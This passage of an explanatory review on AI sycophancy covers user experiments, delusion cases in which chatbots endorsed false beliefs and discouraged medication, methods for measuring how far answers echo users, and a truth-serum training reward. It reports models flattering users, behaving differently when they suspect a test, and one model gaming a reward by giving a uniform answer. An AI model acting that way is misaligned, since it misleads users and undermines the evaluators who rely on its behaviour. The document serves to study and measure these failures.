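Naveed and Fain found a similar pattern in discussions of policy, such as whether to adopt a four-day working week. They divided 200 people among four versions of the same model: one told to put accuracy before agreement, one with no special instructions, and two told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. People changed their ratings in 36–39% of discussions whichever version they used, and their confidence rose by similar amounts. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accurate version and 3.6% of those with the ordinary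 one, although this difference was less certain after correcting for the number of tests. With about 50 people in each group, the study could easily have missed modest effects. The instructions also changed both agreement and tone, so the study can't separate their effects.

These null results make sense if bare agreement mostly leaves people as confident as they were, while disagreement makes some of them less confident. Confidence would then differ a lot between users of sycophantic and disapproving assistants, but only a little between users of sycophantic and neutral ones. A sycophantic assistant would mainly keep users from having doubts they would otherwise have had. One-sided facts can have a larger effect, as the political experiments suggest, and so can examples chosen to fit a guess, as in the number-rule experiment. But three weeks of affirmation about personal problems did not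 produce the steadily rising certainty seen in the simulated conversations.

*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which people who used a chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The kind of chatbot they were given had no significant effect. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the other way round.

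### What warnings change

If people fail to discount echoes because they don't know about them, telling them should help. Ibrahim and colleagues repeated Cheng's live conversation experiment, having 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic assistant. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A stronger version added that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

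The warnings reduced trust in the assistant's integrity by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations. They lowered people's sense of being in the right by only 0.08 or 0.09, which wasn't statistically significant, and didn't significantly change their willingness to make amends. A small benefit remains possible, because the results for feeling in the right are compatible with improvements of up to about 0.2, and the researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 would matter. But the warnings clearly didn't bring people close to treating the assistant's agreement as worthless.

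People also felt just as understood, validated and cared for with the banner as without it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work through these feelings, which a warning about accuracy doesn't address. A simpler possibility is that people learned from the banner that the assistant might be echoing them, but not when it was doing so. Someone who reads that an assistant "may" wrongly agree with them can still believe it agreed this time because they were right.

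More specific warnings look more promising. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a chatbot with a hidden aim tried to talk people into a negative belief and moved them by an average of 15.3 points on a 100-point scale. When the interface pointed out manipulative tactics as the chatbot used them, the shift was only 3.3 points. That resembles Enke and Zimmermann's success in directing attention to the shared signal. However, the chatbot was pushing people towards its own conclusion rather than theirs, so the method might work less well against agreement, which people have less reason to resist. People's confidence rose by about 11 points with or without the warnings.

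### People drawn into false beliefs

Much of the public concern about sycophancy comes from a few severe cases. In June 2025 the *New York Times* reported on Eugene Torres, a New York accountant who had been using ChatGPT for spreadsheets. He asked it about the theory that reality is a simulation and came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. The chatbot encouraged him to give up prescribed medication and have little contact with other people. By early 2026, families had brought five wrongful-death lawsuits connected with such episodes, and plaintiffs have filed more since. In December 2025, 42 US state attorneys general wrote to AI companies demanding safeguards against sycophantic and delusional replies.

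The most detailed evidence comes from the chat logs Mehta and colleagues studied. Many users believed the chatbot was sentient, or that they had made it so. Others had developed grand scientific theories with a mystical element, and the chatbots often encouraged them. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of about 210,000 messages, and the users did so in 15.3% of about 181,000.

Mehta and colleagues then compared two statistical models of the logs to see who was influencing whom. In the first, the user's and the chatbot's earlier messages could affect what the other wrote later. In the second, the chatbot could not affect the user. The first model fitted much better, so a chatbot's endorsement helps predict what the user writes later, even after accounting for what the user had already written.

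This is what one would expect if chatbots strengthened delusions, but it doesn't prove that they did. Something outside the conversation, such as an approaching manic episode, could lead a user first to ask more leading questions, which elicit endorsements, and later to express stronger beliefs. We also can't tell from the logs what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot. Some might have recovered sooner, and others might have found the same encouragement on an internet forum.

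We can't estimate how common the problem is from individual cases either. Researchers and journalists find cases because something went wrong, so they miss people who had similar conversations and came to no harm. They also miss people who were harmed and told nobody. Chatbots also have so many users that many coincidences are inevitable. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to Conlon and Schwardmann. If 1 in 10,000 of them developed delusions each year for reasons unrelated to the chatbot (an invented rate), that would be about 90,000 people a year.

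Cases can still show that something is possible. In the logs, chatbots endorse delusions repeatedly and at length, and a company can try to stop that without knowing how many illnesses doing so would prevent. The trials can't rule out rare, severe harm, because an effect on 1 user in 10,000 would probably not appear among 1,364 people.

### When an echo is harmful

Suppose 100 people each think their two medicines are safe to take together. Each is 70% confident, and 70 of them are right. Each would ring a pharmacist unless they were more than 90% sure, so all 100 would ring, and the pharmacist would correct the 30 who are wrong.

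They first ask an assistant that always echoes them. If they mistake its agreement for the independent judgement of an adviser who is right 90% of the time, they will be 95.5% confident, so nobody will ring and 30 people will take an unsafe combination. If they know that the assistant is an echo, they will stay at 70% and ring as before. The assistant does harm by making an easy and reliable check seem unnecessary, even though it gives nobody a false belief that they didn't already have.

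The same mistake about whether films are getting longer would do no harm. It would also have been harmless if the users had routinely rung the pharmacist anyway. How harmful an echo is therefore depends on whether the user took it for a second opinion, what other checks they had and would still use, and what would follow from being wrong.

People often take echoed agreement for a second opinion. Participants in Cheng's experiments described the sycophantic assistant as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and those who considered their adviser more objective were more strongly affected. Rathje and colleagues found that people regarded sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. The likelihood ratios support almost the opposite judgment.

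Another check helps only if the user can interpret it. The students in Bo and colleagues' study could see how well their models performed after every change, and many still followed bad advice. In one task, the data contained ten low earners for every high earner. A useless model that labelled everyone as low-income would have been right 91% of the time, which a novice could easily mistake for success. An expert would have checked how many high earners the model found.

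In a quarrel, the best check on the user's account is usually the other person, who knows things the user has left out. A user who feels sure of being in the right is less likely to ask them. The other person also suffers some of the harm, although they never chose to consult the assistant. Most quarrels leave time to reconsider and apologize, even a week later, but mixing medicines may leave no time to correct a mistake. The Torres case was especially dangerous because the chatbot discouraged contact with the people most likely to object.

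### A user who was right

It is less obvious whether an echo harms a user who was already right. Unearned confidence could lead even a reliable person to stop checking, as in the earlier example of the accountant. But people sometimes need confidence to act, and then an echo can help them.

Suppose 100 employees each suspect that the guard on a different machine is faulty. Each is 70% confident, and 70 of them are right, but they will only report a fault if they are at least 90% sure, so on their own none of them do. If they consult an assistant that merely echoes them and mistake it for an independent adviser, all 100 will file a report, which uncovers 70 faults and raises 30 false alarms. An independent assistant that is right 90% of the time will agree with 63 of the employees who are right and 3 of those who are wrong, so their reports will uncover 63 faults and raise 3 false alarms.

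The echo finds 7 more faults here but causes 27 more false alarms, so it is better if missing a fault is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm. That is very plausible with dangerous machinery.

The echo was useful, though, because the employees were demanding too much certainty before reporting. If a missed fault is so serious, 70% confidence is already a good reason to report a suspected one. An honest assistant could tell them this, and all 100 would then report their suspicions and uncover the same 70 faults while remaining 70% confident. They would also be less likely to dismiss an engineer who inspected the guard and found nothing wrong. Good advice about when to act can lead people to the same right action as echoed agreement, without misleading them about how much they know.

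This also affects how to read the live conversations in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, because lower willingness to apologise is a harm only for people who had something to apologise for. A participant who had rightly refused to lend money to a dishonest relative may have needed support, and a disapproving assistant could have pressed them into an apology they didn't owe.

### A user who wanted a mirror

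Some users aren't looking for evidence. A person who asks an assistant to turn rough notes into a letter of complaint wants their own view expressed clearly. They would be annoyed if it argued the other side's case, and they lose nothing when it doesn't.

Naveed and Fain asked 198 people to draft two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and then revise them with feedback from one of the four versions of the model. People with the accurate version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others. But the final emails were of similar quality in all four groups, and each group's drafts improved by only about a quarter to a third of a point on a five-point scale. Sycophancy did no detectable damage, though such short and easy emails left little room for any.

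The risk comes when a user stops asking for help with a draft and asks whether it is good. In a separate test, Naveed and Fain compared the ordinary model's feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical work with and without the remark that the user really liked the piece. When the tone differed, the feedback given after the remark was more positive 95% of the time. Even the model version told to put accuracy first was more positive after the remark 65% of the time. If a writer mentions being pleased with a chapter and then asks for a verdict, the feedback will mostly reflect the writer's own opinion.

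After an argument with a partner, someone may likewise want to put their feelings into words and have them acknowledged. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people tried three unlabelled assistants, and 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that it gave better advice. Those who preferred the challenging assistant more often said that it was the most objective. Many people therefore seem to choose a sycophantic assistant to feel understood.

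Echoed agreement can still affect what people do next. People in the three-week trial expressed stronger intentions to act on the sycophantic assistant's advice than on the neutral one's, although they were no more certain of their views. The warning-label results suggest that knowing about sycophancy in general does little to protect people from it. Someone who only wants to be heard can reasonably use an echoing assistant for that. But if they start to wonder whether to leave their partner, the conversation so far has done nothing to help them decide, even if they feel better.

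## Measuring how much of an answer is independent of the user

The earlier examples use invented echo rates. To know how much evidence a real assistant's agreement provides, we need to measure how its answers change with the user's stance. Existing sycophancy tests measure related things, but few of their scores can be converted into a likelihood ratio.

### Answer changes after pushback

SycEval (Fanous et al., 2025) tests whether a model changes its answer when the user objects. The model answers a question in mathematics or medicine, a second model marks the answer, and a rebuttal then disputes it. In Yang and colleagues' version, the rebuttal argues for a plausible wrong answer if the model was right and for the correct answer if it was wrong, using made-up supporting arguments in both cases. The rebuttals come in four strengths, from a bare objection to one with a fake citation. Each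 is used both after the model's answer and in a new conversation just before the question, making eight rebuttals per question.

Changes from right to wrong are called regressive, and changes from wrong to right progressive. According to *PARROT* (2025), a later benchmark, SycEval found an overall sycophancy rate of about 58%, most of it progressive. The models tested are no longer current, but the result shows a lasting problem with counting every change as sycophancy, since most of these changes were to the correct answer. Even separate rates don't show which changes were warranted, because a fake citation can persuade a model to switch to the correct answer.

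An uncertain model will also change some answers when nobody objects. If it gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20%, two fresh attempts will differ 32% of the time. A test should therefore include a condition in which the user asks again without objecting.

Small differences in a test's wording can affect the results as much as the thing it is meant to measure. SycEval reported that models gave in more often when the user's objection came before the answer than after it (61.75% against 56.52% in mathematics), and attributed this to timing. But at the two weakest strengths of objection, only the early one named an alternative answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) added a late objection that also named an alternative, and tested it on small open models. Naming an answer increased how often the models followed the user by 14 to 49 percentage points.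 When both objections named an answer, the timing effect reversed in three of five comparisons.

Gupta and colleagues also moved the formatting instruction from the objection to the question. On the same 36 questions, one model then gave way 19 percentage points more often and another about 8 points less often. They sampled each answer 20 times, because a model that gives way in 20% of its answers would appear never to give way if they checked only its most likely answer.

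### Social validation and longer conversations

*ELEPHANT* (2025) covers advice rather than facts. It defines social sycophancy as protecting a person's desired self-image too much, either by affirming them when they are misguided or by avoiding a correction they need. It compared eight models with human advisers on five such behaviours. The models protected the advice-seeker's self-image far more often than the humans did, and used indirect language in 87% of replies. These results also describe models from 2025.

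A low score on this kind of test doesn't always indicate independence. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of one open model on invented documents about why people use AI. The copy trained on documents saying that users mostly exploit others scored lowest on validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. It also attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests. Its replies were less sycophantic, apparently because it treated users as untrustworthy.

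The most informative results for current models come from *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026). A simulated user talks to an assistant for ten turns, five on each side, following a prepared plan but responding to what the assistant writes. A judge model then scores the conversation separately for sycophancy and for whether the assistant acknowledged the user's feelings and circumstances appropriately. *ELEPHANT* combines the two, so it can count deserved sympathy as a failure.

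The eight models' rates of sycophancy ranged from 26.2% of scenarios for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and GPT-6 Astra's was 27.4%. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced the rate for every model, to 3.1% for Astra and 7.4% for Gemini. But it also made them colder, and Gemini's rate of failing to respond properly to the person rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. Another instruction, which asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth, cut sycophancy by about half or more in the four models tested without making them colder, although the researchers had tuned it to their own scoring rules.

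These percentages don't estimate how often the models are sycophantic in everyday use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, where they could, kept one that a DeepSeek model had failed. The scores also can't provide a likelihood ratio, because the scenarios have no matching user who argues the opposite side.

AI developers report on sycophancy in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model probed Mythos 5.1 in about 4,100 simulated sessions and another judged the transcripts for sycophancy, defined as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition. Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic overall than recent Claude models. Anthropic regards the scores as useful mainly for comparing models, because the judge scores every session for sycophancy,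 even those about something else.

Such comparisons can be correct and still be of little help to users in judging how far to trust a model's agreement. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of users' suggestions in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues. It may well have improved on Sonnet 4.6, particularly in praise and apology, while still following most of the answers users suggest.

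*PARROT* describes another suite, Syco-bench, in which models' scores on different sycophancy tests had correlations below 0.3. A developer who reports only one sycophancy score therefore leaves most of a model's sycophancy unmeasured.

### What an agreement rate misses

The simplest measure, how often an assistant agrees with its users, can't show how independent its answers are. Suppose a user answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. An assistant that is always right will agree with the user 90 times. An assistant that repeats the user's answer to 80 randomly chosen questions and tosses a coin for the other 20 will also agree 90 times, on average. When the first assistant agrees, the user must be right. The second agrees with 90% of the user's correct answers and 90% of their mistakes, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that the user is right.

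A low agreement rate is just as ambiguous. If the user is right about only 20 of 100 difficult questions, an assistant that is always right will agree 20 times. A contrarian assistant that opposes the user on 60 questions and tosses a coin on the other 40 will also agree about 20 times.

To tell these assistants apart, we need to know how often each agrees with correct stances, how often it agrees with wrong ones, and what it would have answered without seeing a stance.

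### Asking each question with both stances

A tester can start with yes/no questions that have known answers. Half of the correct answers should be yes, because a model that tends to say yes would otherwise seem to echo users who say yes. The tester asks each question in three separate new conversations, first neutrally, then with the user saying the answer is yes, and then with the user saying it is no. The rest of the wording should be identical, including any format instructions. If there are too many questions to ask with both stances, the tester can randomly assign one stance to each question.

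Randomly assigned stances work better for this step than real users' stances because they don't depend on how easy the question is. Real users tend to be right about easy questions, which the assistant also tends to get right, so the two would often agree without any echoing.

Suppose the assistant's neutral answers are right 80% of the time. After seeing a stance, it agrees with 90% of correct stances and 60% of wrong ones.

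| | Correct stances | Wrong stances | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral answer matches the stance | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Assistant agrees after seeing the stance | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |

For a user who is right 70% of the time, agreement from the neutral assistant would justify about 90% confidence. If the same assistant has already seen the user's stance, its agreement justifies only about 78%.

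The echo rate is calculated from the cases in which the neutral answer would have contradicted the user's stance. With 500 correct stances and 500 wrong ones, neutral answers would have contradicted 100 of the correct stances and 400 of the wrong ones. The assistant contradicts only 50 and 200, respectively. Half of the contradictions have disappeared in each group, so the echo rate is 0.5.

This gives the tester two estimates of the same quantity. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the assistant isn't echoing at random, and a single echo rate describes it badly.

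We can also express the loss as a share of the original evidence. To combine independent pieces of evidence, we multiply their likelihood ratios, or equivalently add the logarithms, so the logarithm is a natural measure of weight. The logarithm of 1.5 is about 29% of the logarithm of 4, so the assistant's agreement loses about 71% of its weight when the assistant has seen the user's stance. A user would need more than three independent sources this weak to match one neutral answer that agreed with them.

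The tester needs many questions to estimate the ratio precisely. With 500 stances of each kind, sampling error leaves the ratio of 1.5 uncertain by about 0.1 either way. With only 50 of each, it could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 1.9, so the tester could hardly distinguish a useful check from a nearly useless one.

The result also holds only if the user's stance is unrelated to the assistant's own errors, and real users share some of those errors. Suppose the assistant's neutral answers are still 80% accurate overall but match 40% of a user's mistakes instead of 20%. If the user is right 70% of the time and the echo rate is 0.5, the assistant's agreement would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.35.

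### Changing the source of the view

The test so far shows that the assistant follows users, but not whether it would follow anyone. To find out, the tester can attribute the same claim to a third party and state how reliable each source has been, as in the controls described earlier.

On yes/no questions, an assistant should ignore a source that has been right 50% of the time. If the source has been right 90% of the time, even an assistant that was 80% confident of the opposite answer should switch to the source's answer, with about 69% confidence. A stubborn assistant passes only the first test. The tester can then give the user the same stated record as the third party. If the assistant still follows the user more than the third party, the difference can't be due to reliability.

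When the user and another source disagreed, Shapira and colleagues also ran each prompt twice, swapping which answer each endorsed, so that a model's preference for an answer wouldn't look like a preference for whoever endorsed it. They found that models responded especially strongly to results from a lookup tool, and that most responded nearly as strongly when a user merely reported such a result. A test should therefore include users who claim to have looked something up, since the assistant often can't check the claim.

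A user's stance can also reach the assistant in different ways. Suppose the question is whether the Sahara is larger than Australia (it is). The user might write that Australia is larger, or ask why people wrongly believe the Sahara is. Or the assistant might have a stored note from an earlier conversation in which the user wrote a quiz with Australia as the answer. All three reveal the same mistake, but the assistant may respond to them differently.

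A user's stance stored from earlier conversations is easy to overlook because the current message can look neutral. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), people compared replies generated with and without their own past interactions. A controlled test should compare replies given a stored stance with replies given the opposite stance, and with replies given an equally long but irrelevant note, to separate the effect of the stance from the effect of added text.

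The test also needs conversations of different lengths. In Pulipaka and colleagues' scenarios, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply, so a test with only one reply would have missed them. But a user who persists may also offer better arguments, which might warrant a change of answer. To separate sycophancy from warranted changes, *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) presents the same counter-argument either as a user's follow-up or side by side with the original answer for the model to judge. If a model accepts the argument only when a user presses it, the argument alone can't explain the change.

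### Counting the facts it reports

An assistant could give everyone the same verdict and still mislead them by reporting evidence selectively. To check for this, the tester supplies a closed set of facts, half supporting each side, and records which ones the assistant reports.

For example, the set might contain ten true facts about closing a high street to cars, five in favour and five against. The tester asks for the four most important facts, sometimes neutrally and sometimes as a user who supports or opposes the closure. Suppose the neutral reply contains two facts from each side on average, and the reply to a supporter contains three in favour and one against. A supporter then has a 60% chance of seeing any given favourable fact and a 20% chance of seeing an unfavourable one.

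The assistant could report two facts from each side and still favor the user by always picking the weakest facts against them. So independent readers should rate the strength of each fact beforehand, and the tester should vary the order of the list.

In the *FIGS* conversations, models given ordinary instructions failed to weigh the evidence fairly in an average of 18% of the sycophancy scenarios.

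### Mutual information

The echo rate assumes that an assistant either repeats the user or gives its own judgement. But an assistant's answers can also depend on the user in other ways, such as by becoming vaguer when the user is wrong. Mutual information is a more general measure of dependence, defined as how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

For a stance S and an answer A, it is:

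I(S; A) = sum over s and a of P(s, a) × log₂[P(s, a) ÷ (P(s) × P(a))]

Here P(s, a) is the probability of seeing stance s together with answer a, and P(s) and P(a) are the probabilities of each on its own. If the stance makes no difference to the answer, P(s, a) equals P(s) × P(a), so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero. If the tester assigns two stances equally often and can always tell from the answer which one the user held, the total is 1 bit, the information in the toss of a fair coin.

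Take a question whose correct answer is yes, and suppose the assistant's answers to it vary from one attempt to the next in line with the percentages in the table. It says yes to 90% of users who say yes and to 40% of those who say no. With equal numbers of each, the four combinations have these probabilities:

| | Answer is yes | Answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Stance is yes | 45% | 5% |
| Stance is no | 20% | 30% |

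The formula gives about 0.21 bits. It gives zero for the neutral answer, because that answer can't depend on a stance the assistant wasn't given.

The measure also works for hedged replies, numerical estimates or choices of facts, provided the tester can sort them into categories. It detects an assistant that opposes its users as readily as one that echoes them, but it doesn't show which of the two the assistant is doing or whether the dependence was warranted.

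The tester should calculate the answer's dependence on the user's stance separately for each question and then average the results. Otherwise, an assistant that echoed users on half the questions and opposed them on the other half could score zero. The tester also needs many answers to each question. If an assistant chose yes or no at random and answered once under each stance, its two answers would differ half the time. Each difference would look like a full bit of dependence, so the average would be 0.5 bits when the true figure is zero. With 20 answers under each stance, the error shrinks to about 0.02 bits.

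Users often benefit more from knowing how much the answer reveals about the truth once the stance is known. When yes and no are equally likely to be correct, a neutral answer with 80% accuracy provides about 0.28 bits of information about the truth. An answer given after the assistant sees the stance provides about 0.09 bits to someone who knows the stance, roughly a third as much. This fraction is slightly higher than the 29% calculated from agreement alone because it also counts disagreement, which is still strong evidence when it occurs.

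### Do users correct more of their mistakes?

An independent answer is useful only if people respond to it sensibly, so the last step is a trial with real users. Participants first answer a set of questions alone. The tester then randomly assigns them to reconsider their answers alone, consult an assistant that has seen their answers, or consult the same assistant without showing it their answers. The first group is necessary because people find some of their own mistakes by looking again. The difference between the other two groups shows how much harm revealing a stance does.

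Suppose people start with 70 correct answers out of 100, use the assistant from the example, and change their answer whenever it disagrees. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that its errors are independent of theirs.

| | Mistakes corrected | Correct answers lost | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant hasn't seen their answers | 24 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 80 |
| Assistant has seen their answers | 12 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 75 |

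Both versions help, but revealing the answers halves the number of mistakes that people correct. The tester must also count the correct answers lost, because an assistant that disagreed with everything would help these users correct all 30 mistakes but also talk them out of all 70 correct answers.

People should also rate their confidence before and after consulting the assistant. The sycophantic assistant endorses 18 of their 30 mistakes, while the independent one endorses 6. If people become much more confident in those 18, the sycophantic assistant may harm them even though it raised their score, as in the example of the medicines.

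### Where the test can fail

Many questions that people bring to an assistant, such as whether to forgive a friend, have no agreed answer. The tester then can't sort stances into correct and wrong ones or calculate a likelihood ratio, but can still compare the answers given to people with opposite stances. If the assistant tells 90% of those who favour forgiveness to forgive, and 40% of those who oppose it, the stance makes a difference of 50 percentage points. When every answer is either an echo or the assistant's own judgement, this difference equals the echo rate. It can show that advice depends on what users want to hear, but not which advice is better. The tester also has to keep the facts of the case the same, because people with different stances usually describe different events.

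A second difficulty is that assistants may echo the user more when they are unsure. Suppose half the questions are easy, with neutral accuracy of 95% and an echo rate of 0.1, and half are hard, with neutral accuracy of 65% and an echo rate of 0.9. The averages are 80% and 0.5, as in the worked example, but the likelihood ratio of agreement is about 6.6 on the easy questions and 1.03 on the hard ones. A user who relied on the averages would trust the assistant's agreement too much on the hard questions, where they most need help.

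The tester could detect the problem because the two estimates of the echo rate would differ. In this case the assistant agrees with 96% of correct stances and 54% of wrong ones, which gives estimates of 0.8 and about 0.43. The tester should then group the questions by how consistently the assistant answers them in neutral form, and report each group separately.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes a model that reasons about how it will be graded from one that acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the result. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 said it suspected a test significantly more often than earlier models did. Anthropic's study of Mythos 5.1's internal workings also found signs of awareness that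 the model hadn't expressed, so a model that doesn't mention a test may still be aware of it.

Repeating the same question with opposite stances is a fairly recognisable pattern, so the assistant may suspect a test and echo the user less. Suppose it normally echoes the user 50% of the time, but only 10% of the time when it suspects a test, which happens in 60% of trials. The measured echo rate would be 26%, about half the true rate. Testers can reduce this problem by running each version in a separate conversation and taking their wording from real messages. The trial with real users is the best safeguard because its conversations are much harder to distinguish from ordinary use.

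The last difficulty arises if developers train on the test. Rewarding a model for contradicting wrong stances would also teach it to contradict correct ones, unless the developer penalised that too. Pulipaka and colleagues released *FIGS* only for evaluation because a model trained on its scores could learn to satisfy the judge without becoming more honest. A better training reward would have to favour the model's own judgement without favouring disagreement itself.

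### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (August 2026), Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy tried to build such a reward without using any correct answers. They adapted the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004 for surveys in which nobody can check the responses. It rewards people for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted.

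Mytsyk and colleagues treat 64 responses from one model to the same prompt as the group. The prompt contains a true/false question and the user's view of it. Each response gives an answer and predicts what percentage of people would say "true". The reward has two parts:

1. The information score is the logarithm of an answer's actual share of the group divided by its predicted share. It is positive if the answer is more common than predicted.
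2. The prediction score is higher the closer a response's prediction comes to the group's actual answers.

Training then makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely.

Their model of sycophancy is essentially the one used here for echoes, with λ as the echo rate. If w is the distribution of the model's own answers and e_v stands for certainty in the user's view v, the distribution of the answers it actually gives is:

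ŵ = (1 − λ)w + λe_v

If λ is 0.5, the user wrongly says "true" and 80% of the model's own judgements are "false", then 60% of the group will say "true", as in the worked example.

Rewarding agreement with the majority would reinforce the user's mistake. The Bayesian Truth Serum doesn't, because the group's predictions already allow for many echoes. Suppose each response's prediction allows for the echoes correctly, but treats it as equally likely that 80% of the model's own judgements are "true" or that 80% are "false". If the model's own judgement in one response is "false", that is evidence that its judgement in the others is too, so that response predicts that 34% of the group will say "false". If its own judgement is "true", the prediction is 16%.

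The method takes the geometric mean of the predictions, which is about 29% for "false" and 69% for "true". The actual shares are 40% and 60%. "False" is more common than predicted, so it earns about +0.31, while "true" is less common than predicted and earns about −0.14. The honest minority therefore earns more than the majority, which includes the answers that echo the user. If the model's own judgements had mostly been "true", agreeing with the user would have earned the higher reward.

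In large enough groups, an honest answer provably earns more on average than a sycophantic one when the predictions are accurate. This does not prove that training will reduce the echo rate.

In the main experiment, they trained SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on 800 true/false questions and tested it on 100 others. Adding the user's view changed 23% of its answers before training and 4% afterwards. Training raised its accuracy from 80% to 93% when it saw the user's view. Its accuracy without the view fell by 2 points, which could easily be chance.

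The share of answers that change is lower than the echo rate, because echoing a user doesn't change the answer when the model would have agreed anyway. If half of the users' views matched the model's neutral answers, shares of 23% and 4% would correspond to echo rates of about 46% and 8%.

The method worked less well on other models. On three of the five the researchers tried, the share of changed answers moved by less than 10 points, which was not statistically significant, and with the ordinary prompt it rose slightly. In a separate test with repeated pushback, all five models held their positions for longer, but the improvement was statistically significant in only three. The models had 3 to 4 billion parameters, and the researchers ran each experiment once.

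Training on questions with known answers was also slightly more effective than the new method. A version of the synthetic-data method mentioned earlier cut SmolLM3's rate of changed answers to 1% with about one eightieth of the computation. The new method is therefore most attractive where correct answers are scarce, but its tests used questions with known answers.

It is also unclear why the method works. The prediction score doesn't depend on which answer a response gives, yet rewarding that score alone reduced changed answers by about 14 points, compared with 19 for the full reward. The researchers suggest that the prompt may have helped by telling the model it would be rewarded for surprisingly common answers.

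Even a perfect version of the reward would favor the model's own beliefs, whether or not they were true. If most of the 64 responses shared a misconception, training would preserve it. The reward also can't distinguish a group that always reports its beliefs from one that always reports the opposite, so the method depends on the model being mostly truthful when training starts.

Rewarding the information score alone produced a more obvious failure. SmolLM3 began to give the same answer to every question, so the user's view almost never changed its answer with the prompt used in training. It was nearly free of sycophancy by that measure, but it was right only about half the time.
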